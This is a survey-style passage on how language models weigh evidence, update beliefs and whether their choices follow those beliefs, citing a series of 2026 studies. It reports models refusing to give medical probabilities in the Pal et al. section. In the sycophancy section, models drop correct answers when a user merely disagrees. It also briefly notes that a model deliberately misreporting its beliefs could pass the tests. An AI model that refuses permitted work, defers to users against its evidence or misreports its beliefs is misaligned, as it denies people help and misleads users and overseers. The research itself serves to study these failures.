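### How much evidence stands behind a belief

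Two models can both say 0.50 and still respond very differently to the next piece of news. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is how many new observations it is worth. An observer who starts with no view about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should predict heads with probability

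(k + 1) / (n + 2).

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a belief of 0.50 that a coin will land heads. If the next toss is heads, the first belief rises to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

To measure weight, Li and colleagues give a model some old evidence with a proportion π of heads and then m new tosses with a proportion κ. They vary both proportions and fit

final estimate = c + aπ + Sκ.

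The weight of the old evidence is w = m × a / S, where m is the number of new tosses, a is the old proportion's influence on the final estimate, and S is the new proportion's influence. If there are 16 new tosses and the old proportion has twice as much influence as the new one, the old evidence counts as much as 32 tosses. For a Bayesian, w equals the number of old tosses.

They tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The old evidence was either a record that listed all 64 tosses in order or a summary that gave only the totals. Both carry the same information, so both should be worth 64. The models answered without reasoning, and two questions that should have the same answer gave different weights:

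| Model | Record, "How many heads in the next 100?" | Summary, same question | Record, "How likely is heads next?" | Summary, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the record was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary was worth 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The difference also appears without fitting a line. Li and colleagues took records and summaries that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record.

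Li and colleagues propose that this happens because a model keeps no count of its evidence and works out its belief afresh each time from the text in its prompt. Their results with reasoning support the idea. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum. The 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether presented as a summary or a record. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Of three proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record.

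All of this concerns coin tosses, where evidence comes in equal units. Still, a trial report can list every patient or give only the totals, and either version might bring a model's belief to 0.667. If the tester then shows the model a second trial with worse results, its belief could fall much further after one version than after the other. Testers who present evidence in several rounds should therefore keep the format the same throughout, and should not assume that equal beliefs will change by the same amount when new evidence arrives.

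### Entrenchment and overreaction

A study by He and colleagues found that models stick to their opinions. Akke and colleagues used the same score with a correction for noise and found the opposite. In each of ten rounds, five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose which proteins, molecules or reaction conditions to test next and were given real results from existing datasets. One version of the prompt gave full chemical names, another replaced the names with labels but kept the chemical properties, and a third disguised the task as a puzzle with options such as "birch" and "Lamborghini". Another model read each model's reasoning and estimated the probability it gave to each ingredient being in the best combination. These estimates correlated at 0.76 with beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose.

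Besides calculating the Martingale Score, Akke and colleagues compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. In this test, movement is usually the squared change in belief, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). The two should match, as they do in the treatment example, where the average squared change is 0.36 × 0.267² + 0.64 × 0.15² = 0.04 and average uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.24 to 0.20. Beliefs that swing back and forth without becoming more certain have excess movement. The models had excess movement and a negative Martingale Score at every step and in all three versions of the prompt. Their first update was about three times as large as the later ones.

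A rational agent with badly calibrated priors would produce the same pattern as one that overreacts. Suppose an agent gives 0.9 to claims that are true 60% of the time and 0.1 to claims that are true 40% of the time. Conclusive evidence then lowers its probabilities for the first group by 30 points on average and raises those for the second by 30, for a score of −0.75, even though every update is correct. Poor calibration could explain some of the large first update when the models knew the chemistry. It is a less convincing explanation for the disguised puzzle, where they had little reason to hold confident priors, or for later rounds, when their beliefs already rested on data. Akke and colleagues are probably right that the models gave a few noisy results too much weight.

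Their finding is compatible with entrenchment because He and colleagues gave the models no new information between the first belief and the second. The models only reasoned further about what they already had, which can strengthen a model's existing opinion without preventing it from shifting sharply in response to new data. The scores also varied by subject, with the lowest for forecasts and the highest for contested opinions. DeepSeek R1 was clearly less prone to entrenchment than the other models.

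The same model can overreact to new evidence or underreact to it, depending on the format of the earlier evidence. When predicting the next hundred tosses, Qwen3-32B treated a record of 64 tosses as if it contained 24, so 16 new tosses had about twice the influence they should have had. It treated the summary as if it covered 128 tosses, which gave the new ones only about half their proper influence. A test that used only one format would therefore miss one of these errors.

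Reasoning removes much of the error when the evidence can be counted or put into a formula, as in the coin tosses and the simple version of ProteinWorld. The models in the chemistry experiments also reasoned, but they had to judge how much a few results implied, and they still overreacted. A report about a treatment is more like the chemistry experiments, so a model that does well on coin tosses may still change its beliefs by the wrong amount after reading one.

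A correct update also leaves unrelated beliefs unchanged. *AGM-Bench*, a benchmark of 2,400 logic problems in which new statements contradict old ones, found that seven models nearly always accepted the new statement but often dropped other beliefs that it didn't affect. After several successive revisions, they also kept information that a later statement had withdrawn. Reasoning models handled a single revision better but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. These are failures of logic rather than probability, but a tester can look for the same pattern by adding a few questions about unrelated claims, such as whether a different treatment works. If those beliefs also move, the report has had an effect beyond the evidence it gives about the treatment.

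## Testing whether choices follow the changed beliefs

After the favourable trial report, a model might state a belief of 0.667 and still pick S. Whether that is a mistake depends on how it valued the payoffs before it read the report. In the central test, the tester therefore combines the utilities inferred from the model's baseline choices with the belief it states after the evidence, and checks whether the model picks the option they favour. The tester has to fix the utilities in advance, because refitting them after the evidence can explain almost any choice.

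### The threshold for acting

Suppose one option is better if a claim is true and the other is better if it is false. Let B be the utility gained by taking the first option instead of the second when the claim is true, and C the utility lost by doing so when it is false. At belief p, the first option has the higher expected utility when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C).

If utility equals money, choosing R over S gains 50 when the treatment works and loses 50 when it doesn't, so the threshold is 0.50. But suppose the model's baseline choices imply that a sure 50 has a utility of 0.60, on a scale where nothing is 0 and 100 is 1. Then the gain B is 0.40, the loss C is 0.60, and the threshold is 0.60. A belief of 0.667 is above both thresholds, so the model should pick R.

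Only the ratio of B to C matters. If B is r times C, the threshold is 1 / (r + 1), so three questions that look quite different should get the same answer when r is 2:

- **A stated threshold.** Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- **Error costs.** Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. Not screening has an expected cost of 2p and screening has one of 1 − p, so screening is better when p is above 1/3.
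- **A bet.** Accepting gains 2 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise. The expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/3.

A model that puts the probability at 40% should answer yes to all three, and one that puts it at 25% should answer no to all three.

This assumes that the model maximizes expected points. Buchak's cautious agent with r(p) = p² would accept the bet only at probabilities above 0.58, because declining carries no risk. With the error costs, the same agent would screen at probabilities above 0.27, because neither option is safe and missing a sick patient is the worse error. A model that needs a higher probability to bet than to screen may therefore hold the same belief in both choices and have a stable dislike of risk.

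### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used these matched questions to test nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and considers screening for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies, and considers voting out a particular player. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and predicts which of two conditions had the higher average outcome.

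Each model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the claim was, one each for an answer as a number, as a range and in words such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision. The other twelve used stated thresholds, error costs or bets, each with r set to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The model's numerical probabilities scatter around z. For a decision, the probability P of acting follows

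ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)),

where α and β are fitted separately for each prompt and β must be positive, so a higher belief always makes action more likely. The model acts half the time at the belief where the right-hand side is zero, which is its fitted threshold. A larger β makes the switch at the threshold sharper.

For the treatment example, the same curve with a threshold of 0.60 and a β of 4 predicts that a model will pick R in 4% of answers at a belief of 0.40 and in 76% at a belief of 0.667. If the model picks R in 70% of answers after the report, that is close to the prediction, so a tester has no reason for concern even though the model picks S in the other 30%.

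To check the assumption, Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on some cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order. Random guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Concordance was much lower for less capable models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not improve the predictions.

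They also predicted answers to questions of a type left out of the fit, such as bets after fitting only stated thresholds and error costs, or questions in a new area. This still worked well for the best models but considerably worse for the others.

A model can have high concordance and still act at the wrong threshold. If a model told to act at 33.3% always waits until its belief reaches 60%, its decisions still follow its beliefs perfectly, but it gets every case between 33.3% and 60% wrong. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest, followed by Qwen3 32B and then the small Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models also had different thresholds for equivalent questions, and often needed a higher belief to accept a bet. Caution could explain that difference, but the difference largely disappeared in the strongest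 models.

For the best models, a single stated probability predicted choices nearly as well as all the other answers combined. It achieved more than 90% of their predictive performance above chance, so if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. A tester working with a strong model can therefore ask for a probability directly and expect it to be a good guide to the model's choices.

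It is less clear how much this reveals about a lasting belief, because every prompt told the model to reason before answering. A capable model could estimate a probability afresh each time, compare it with the threshold and act accordingly. Its answers would then agree because it makes similar estimates from the same profile. This hardly matters for predicting choices unless the estimates vary.

Smolin and Wilder measured that variation in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each area, they had the model write five separate lines of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Using answers given after the same reasoning also improved predictions of the model's other answers, sometimes substantially.

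This can make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose that after the trial report, half of a model's lines of reasoning lead to a belief of 0.55 and the other half to 0.78. The average is close to 0.667, so a tester with a threshold of 0.60 expects R, but the model correctly picks S half the time. The tester can avoid this problem by saving each line of reasoning and continuing it twice, once asking for a probability and once for a choice. Both answers then follow the same reasoning, and neither can influence the other.

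### A different patient or a new test result

Smolin and Wilder asked each model about 500 different patients and found that, in capable models, a single inferred belief about each patient linked the model's probability answers to its screening decisions. They never gave a model new information about a patient it had already assessed. They leave tasks that go beyond single decisions to later work.

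A model could pass their test and still fail the one with new evidence, because comparing patients doesn't detect two possible errors. A model that has already recommended against screening may raise its stated probability after an abnormal urine test but still repeat the recommendation, whereas a model reading a new profile has no earlier answer to repeat. A model may also give a late test result too much or too little weight compared with the same result on the original list.

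Comparing choices across cases is still useful as a first step because it shows where the threshold lies. A tester can estimate the curve from many patients, keep it fixed, and then add a test result to individual profiles. Some results should move the belief across the threshold, and others should move it by a similar amount without crossing. If the choices change only in the first group, they are following the belief. If they change equally in both, the model may just be reacting to receiving a test result.

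### Bets against stated beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, gave seven models a random part of a patient's record, such as age and blood glucose, and measured each model's belief that the patient had diabetes. They revealed the rest of the record in a second message and measured the belief again. They also asked the models for the likelihoods and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second belief should have been. The typical gap between the measured and calculated beliefs was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the belief based on the full record predicted the diagnosis less well than the belief based on part of it.

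The method probably exaggerates the problem. The models had to reply with a single letter, T for diabetic or F for not, and Pal and colleagues treated the probability of T as the model's estimate of the chance of diabetes. But a model can reasonably answer F every time if it puts that chance at 45%, and T every time if it puts it at 55%, so a small, correct update across 50% would look like a jump from near 0 to near 1. Pal and colleagues tried asking for a number instead, but the models often refused to give medical probabilities.

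Their second experiment tested choices using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's belief about a question, then asked it to bet at odds set by the site's forecast. If a ticket that pays $1 when the answer is yes costs $0.50, and the model believes yes has a probability of 0.60, it should bet on yes. How much it should bet depends on its goal. A model told to maximize its expected money should stake everything, while one told to maximize the expected logarithm of its money should stake 20%. Most of the models handled these goals correctly in artificial examples like coin tosses.

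On the real questions, the models often bet on the wrong side. No model bet on the side its own belief implied more than 79% of the time under any condition, and the GPT models chose the wrong side in most cases. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero would have been.

Moving partway towards the market price can't explain a bet against a model's stated belief. The models could reasonably have treated the price as evidence, since they stated their beliefs before seeing it and the prompt described the market as fair. But a model that believes 0.60, sees a price of 0.50 and revises its belief to 0.54 should still bet on yes. If it adopts the price completely, it has no reason to bet on either side.

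The one-letter measure could explain some of these bets. A model with a belief of 0.60 should bet on no when the price is 0.80, but if it answers T 95% of the time, the measure implies it should bet on yes. Pal and colleagues also found mismatches when the models stated their probabilities in words, so the measure cannot explain all of them.

Each model's betting directions under the two goals correlated at about 0.85 to 0.90, so the bets were not random. Something stable other than the model's reported belief guided them. It could have been a different estimate formed after seeing the price, or a habit such as favouring the unlikely side. A tester who had looked only at the bets would have seen consistent choices and might have credited the model with stable preferences.

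### Tests that assume no particular utilities

A prediction can fail either because the choice doesn't follow the belief or because the tester is using the wrong utilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* by using two conditions that hold whatever the utilities are, as long as they stay fixed. The conditions apply to any agent that roughly maximizes expected utility, even if its choices are noisy.

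One condition is that a stated belief should reflect all the relevant information the model has about the claim. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 40 as sick and 60 as healthy. If 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 turn out to be sick, the stated probability was right on average, but the diagnoses separated sick patients from healthy ones better than the probability did. The model therefore used information that its stated belief left out. Statisticians call this condition conditional independence, meaning that the choice and the truth should be independent given the stated belief.

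The other condition is that choices move in a consistent direction as the belief rises. With only R and S, the share of answers that pick R must never fall when the belief goes up, wherever the threshold lies. If a model picks R in 10% of answers at a belief of 0.25, in 50% at 0.40 and in 30% at 0.667, no fixed utilities can explain the pattern. For three or more options, the test is whether any fixed utilities could explain the pattern.

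Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Conditional independence failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure the size of the failure, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the true diagnosis from the stated belief, then added the choice as a second predictor. Adding the choice reduced the prediction error by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and by 15% for Llama. The models did better on the other test, which checks whether choices move with belief. Choices moved strictly with belief in nine combinations and were compatible with a weaker version of the condition in six. The only clear violation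 was by Llama on fever.

Noise in a model's reported belief could cause the first failure even if its choices are consistent with its underlying belief. If that belief is 0.40 but the model happens to write 0.30, its choice in another conversation still reflects the 0.40, and so adds information that the report lacks. Averaging several reports would reduce this problem. When Smolin and Wilder ran a related test using a belief inferred from all 16 answers, the remaining relative violation was below 5% for highly capable models. That figure is somewhat favourable to the models because the 16 answers include the decisions being tested.

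Passing both tests shows only that a sensible agent with the stated beliefs could have made these choices. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass. The conditional independence test requires the true outcomes, so it works for real patients but not for the invented treatment that R depends on. The test of direction doesn't require them, so it works for both. It is a good first check, because there is no reason to estimate a threshold for a model that fails it.

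Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's probability for a diagnosis equalled the average of the probabilities it gave after learning a further fact about the patient, as the averaging rule for beliefs requires. The models often did poorly, and those whose choices tracked their stated beliefs were not reliably better. A tester therefore has to measure both whether a model gets the probabilities right and whether it acts on them, because these are separate skills.

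### Working out the implied utilities

Instead of assuming utilities, a tester can estimate them from beliefs and choices together. The same group, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with the same models and medical tasks. They assigned one cost to diagnosing a healthy patient, another to missing a sick one and a third to deferring. The probability of choosing an option is then

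P(option) = exp(−expected cost of the option) / sum of the same expression over all options.

Suppose the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring, and the model's belief that the patient is sick is 0.30. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing the disease, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The formula then predicts that the model will diagnose the disease 35% of the time, rule it out 21% of the time and defer 43% of the time. A computer adjusts the penalties until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. Only the ratios between the penalties have a clear meaning, because their overall scale also reflects how noisy the choices are.

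Yamin and colleagues then counted how often the model's actual choice was the one with the lowest expected cost. They compared the inferred costs with the costs that the models reported when asked:

| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
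| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own trade-offs badly, so a tester shouldn't ask questions such as "How much worse is a missed case?" instead of measuring baseline choices. The middle column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in some tasks the models almost always deferred. Assuming a small penalty for deferring is enough to predict those choices, but that doesn't show that the models weigh anything.

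The last column matters most for a stability test. When Yamin and colleagues copied a model's own probability from another conversation into the prompt, its choices became much more regular, but the implied costs also changed. The models deferred less, as if deferring had a higher cost.

The same thing happened when Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probability. If the number had corrected only the beliefs, the old costs should have predicted how much the decisions would improve, but those predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. When they also let the costs change, the correlation rose to 0.75, so text containing only a probability had apparently changed the trade-off between errors.

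The models' values may not have changed. A number in the prompt gives a model something to calculate with, and the model may then calculate instead of deferring out of habit. In that case, the original choices might not have reflected a stable trade-off. A tester can reduce this problem by putting a probability in the baseline prompt too. If the baseline prompt gives experts' estimate of the chance of success as 40% and the second prompt gives it as 67%, the presence of a number can't explain a difference in the model's choices.

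### Why the studies disagree

Pal and colleagues found that models often bet against their beliefs, while Smolin and Wilder found that a single belief predicts nearly everything a capable model does. The results of the two papers by Yamin's group fall in between. The choice of models explains part of the difference. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the Gemini 2.5 models and three small open models, whereas Smolin and Wilder's best results come from the much newer GPT-5.6 family. Smolin and Wilder's comparison is the best evidence that capability matters, because all nine of their models answered the same questions and the weaker ones did worse.

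The measures differ too. Concordance measures whether a model puts cases in the right order, while a bet counts as wrong if it falls on the wrong side of a price. A model that always acts at too high a threshold would do well on concordance and badly on the bets. Smolin and Wilder's models also reasoned before every answer, while Pal and colleagues took some of their models' beliefs from a single letter.

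The tasks also differ. A patient profile contains the same information whether the question is about probability or screening, but a betting question adds a market price. No study has given old and new models the same task with both measures, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes. It is reasonable to expect a current reasoning model's choices to follow its beliefs closely when the question states the threshold or the costs, but less safe to expect this when the model has to supply the trade-off itself. Even at high reasoning effort, the inferred costs matched GPT-5's choices in only about three-quarters of cases until the prompt included a probability.

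### Choices over many rounds

Evidence often arrives a little at a time, with a choice after each piece. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied this by having the open models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play three games with hidden information: a repeated game with two actions, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know a secret word. They asked the models about their beliefs and also trained linear probes to read information about the opponent from the models' internal activity.

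Updating got worse as the games went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in the decoded beliefs with the change that Bayes' theorem required. The correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the two-action games and by the third turn in the other two games. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. A test that stops after one or two pieces of evidence would miss this decline.

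The models made poor use of their beliefs when choosing actions. In the two-action games, choosing the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This percentage overstates the problem, because even a model that picks the best action 99% of the time would earn slightly more by always picking it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, although its decoded beliefs would have supported nearly perfect play. The same pattern appeared with the models' stated beliefs.

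Some of this shortfall has nothing to do with beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs independently at random, so in half of all such games one action has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A model that picks the worse action in those games has misread the payoffs or preferred a label. The models had a strong bias towards the letter A, often giving it a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply, and giving B a much lower probability when B was best. They also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions mostly closed in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

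A probe can find information that the model doesn't use when it chooses. To check whether the model uses the decoded beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues altered its internal activity to push those beliefs in a chosen direction. In the two-action games, the model's actions shifted in the intended direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that the decoded beliefs influence the choices, but only weakly.

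### Sticking with a losing option

A model that keeps making the same choice as evidence against that choice accumulates may not have a firm preference, even if it appears to. Reversal learning, a standard task in psychology, shows why. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), three models chose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 gold coins on each visit. The chance of winning was either 80% on one planet and 20% on the other, or 50% on both. These odds changed repeatedly, and the prompt warned that they could change but didn't say when.

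| | Switched after a loss | Total wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 84 to 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% to 24% | 126 to 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% to 24% | 120 to 131 |
| Human reference group | 50% | 137 |

The ranges cover two schedules, one with the odds changing in a fixed order and one in a random order. After a win, all three models repeated their choice more than 93% of the time.

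Staying after a single loss can be sensible. Suppose one planet wins 80% of the time and the other wins 20%, and a player is 90% sure of having chosen the better one. One loss lowers that confidence to 69%, so the player should stay. A second loss lowers it to 36%, so the player should switch. The human rate of switching after a loss, 50%, is therefore not a standard of rationality. But DeepSeek almost never switched after a loss, and it won far less often than people did.

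Wang and colleagues fitted learning models to find out why. In the simplest one, each planet has a value Q, and after a result of +1 or −1 the value of the chosen planet changes by

η × (result − Q),

where η is the learning rate, fitted separately for wins and losses. The probability of choosing planet E over planet V is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q_E − Q_V))), so a larger β makes the player choose the higher value more consistently.

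Suppose a planet has a value of 0.6, the alternative has a value of 0, and choosing the planet leads to a loss. With DeepSeek's fitted loss rate of 0.026, the planet's value falls to 0.56, and the model repeats its choice with probability 87%. With Gemini's rate of 0.26, the value falls to 0.18, and the probability of repeating the choice is 80%. With the human group's rate of 0.755, the value falls to −0.61 and the probability is 31%. DeepSeek usually repeats its choice because it learns little from the loss. Gemini learns more, but its high β makes it strongly favor the higher-valued option even when the difference is small.

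A second version of the model has another way to produce the same behaviour. After a win on one planet, it also lowers the value of the other, as if that planet would have lost. Gemini and GPT-5.2 had high values for this effect, which means that a preferred option lowers the value of its rival without any direct evidence against it. Wang and colleagues caution that such parameters describe the choices and shouldn't be taken literally as mental processes. A simple tendency to continue the pattern in the listed history could produce similar numbers.

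None of these explanations involves liking a planet. A coin is worth the same on both planets, and the prompt told the models to collect as many as possible, so the repeated choices must come from how the models learned the values or turned them into choices. A model that keeps picking S after several favourable reports could be doing so for the same reasons, so a steady choice is weak evidence of a steady preference.

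*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) reports what looks like a similar rigidity in GPT-4.1, although the experiment is harder to interpret. The model played a slot machine for up to 50 rounds in the role of a rich, middle-income or poor person, making 6,950 decisions in all. The poor persona played 37.4 rounds on average, the middle-income one 7.8 and the rich one 1.1. The poor persona's rating of the risk barely changed as it played (the correlation between rating and round number was 0.032). Dubedy concludes that the model hardly updates its beliefs from experience.

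The differences in play can't show what GPT-4.1 itself values, because the prompts set the goals. The rich persona had instructions to preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, while the poor persona had instructions to take calculated risks. The flat ratings are also ambiguous, because they combine three machines with different odds and the rating is a score from 0 to 100 rather than a probability of winning. A model that learned everything in the first few rounds would also show almost no trend over the remaining ones.

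Comparing the machines gives better evidence of weak learning. One machine won 50% of the time and another 35%, but GPT-4.1's average fairness scores for them were 60.0 and 54.3. A win paid as much as a loss cost, so playing made money on average only if the chance of winning was above 50%. Someone who started with no view of the odds and saw 7 wins in 20 rounds would estimate that chance at 36% and stop. A player who continues may not have learned that the odds are poor, or may know it and be following an instruction to take risks.

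The study can't distinguish between those two explanations because it didn't include a question about the probability of winning. That question would also help explain why a model keeps picking S after the trial report. If the model answers 0.42, that suggests it learned little from the report or distrusts it. If it answers 0.667, its baseline choices over tickets with stated chances show whether it is being cautious or failing to act on its belief.

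## Separating evidence from other effects of context

A trial report could change a model's choice from S to R through its evidence or through its other features. It lengthens the prompt, introduces a medical topic, has a particular tone and source, and may hint at the answer the user wants. A context effect is a change in answers that earlier text in the conversation causes by some means other than its evidence. To detect one, a tester has to compare the report with texts that share some but not all of its features.

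### Comparison conditions

In the treatment example, the tester would ask the model to choose between R and S in six kinds of conversation:

- with no text before the question;
- after a control text, which resembles the report in length and style but carries no relevant information, such as a report on a trial of road surfaces;
- after the favourable report;
- after an unfavourable report of equal strength;
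- after the favourable report with a less reliable source, such as an anonymous post;
- after the user says that R is the better choice, without giving a reason.

Each possible cause predicts a different pattern of changes from the first condition:

| Cause | Control text | Favourable report | Unfavourable report | Favourable report, doubtful source | User's bare opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
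| Evidence | None | Towards R | Towards S | Smaller move towards R | Little or none |
| Length | Some change | Same change | Same change | Same change | None |
| Medical topic | None | Some change | Same change | Same change | None |
| Deference to the user | None | Towards R | Towards S | Towards R, as far as before | Towards R |

For each of the two reports, a model would be expected to respond the same way whether it was weighing the evidence or deferring, so a tester who used only those reports could not tell which it was doing. Tone needs a separate check, such as a cheerful control text and a favourable report written in flat language.

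The unfavourable report is an especially useful comparison because it can match the favourable one almost word for word. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) shows how to build such a pair from gene-expression data by reversing the sign of the measured effect and leaving its statistical significance unchanged. It then checked whether both results together shifted a model's log-odds by the sum of the shifts each produced alone. The average discrepancy was 0.26 decibels for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.55 for Claude Opus 5, or factors of about 1.06 and 1.43 in the odds. The discrepancy would also be zero for a model that ignored both results, so the tester still has to check that each one has an effect.

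A matched pair of reports, one favourable and one unfavourable, lets the tester separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of features both reports share. Suppose the favourable report raises the log-odds of the model's belief by 1.5 and the unfavourable one lowers them by 0.5. The average change, +0.5, is the effect of length, topic and anything else the reports have in common. The remaining 1.0 in each direction is the effect of the evidence in each report. This calculation assumes that the model would give equal weight to equally strong favourable and unfavourable reports, which is doubtful.

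### Disagreement with and without reasons

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared bare disagreement with evidence on factual and mathematical questions. After a model answered, they sent one of three messages. The first named a wrong answer as the user's own view and asked whether the model was sure. The second supplied a reference note supporting the right answer, and the third gave the same note as something the user thought. They measured how often the first message made a model abandon a right answer, and how often the other two made it correct a wrong one:

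| Model | Abandoned a right answer after bare disagreement | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected a wrong answer after the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Deferring to a user can be rational. Llama 3.2 3B was right only 59.7% of the time on one set of fact-checking questions, so it might have had reason to trust a confident user. But on those questions it abandoned 96.8% of its right answers when the user just named a wrong one, and corrected only 57.3% of its wrong answers when the user presented a passage supporting the right one. It corrected 86.8% when the same passage appeared as a reference note, so it could usually draw the right conclusion from it. Reasonable trust in the user can't easily explain why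 the user's unsupported opinion had more effect than the user's evidence, although the 96.8% and 57.3% rates come from different questions.

The experiment did not include an irrelevant note as a control. Some wrong answers might have changed after any second message, and this control would have shown how many.

Ma and colleagues also trained the models to resist pressure, which in many cases made the models worse at using evidence. On the fact-checking questions, the training reduced the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave way to pressure by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected errors by about 50 points. A test that measures only whether a model sticks to its answers would count this damage as an improvement in stability.

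Other studies found more sensitivity to reasons. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models were more likely to accept a rebuttal when their original answer was wrong, and rebuttals with fuller reasoning led to more corrections. When a model changed its answer, a second model rated the rebuttal's reasoning only 0.89 points higher than the original's on a 25-point scale. The results in *SWAY* (2026) are closer to the pattern predicted in the evidence row. When Claude Sonnet reasoned before answering, it agreed with a claim more often after supporting evidence and less often after refuting evidence, while questions that presupposed an answer had almost no effect.

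### Debates and long reading

Much of the text in a model's context arrives gradually, through discussion or reading. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this text. They recorded a model's answer to a question, had the model do a task that filled its context with text, and asked the question again.

Some tasks were designed to change the model's answer. In these, two models debated safety questions and moral dilemmas, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In tasks without that aim, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or researched a political topic on the web, and then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control.

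What Geng and colleagues call a stated belief is a choice between supporting and opposing a statement, so on a question of policy it is closer to a stated preference. They measured behaviour by the action a model chose in a task, such as buying plastic or reusable utensils. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed sides:

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated | Reading: behaviour | Research: stated | Research: behaviour |
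|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
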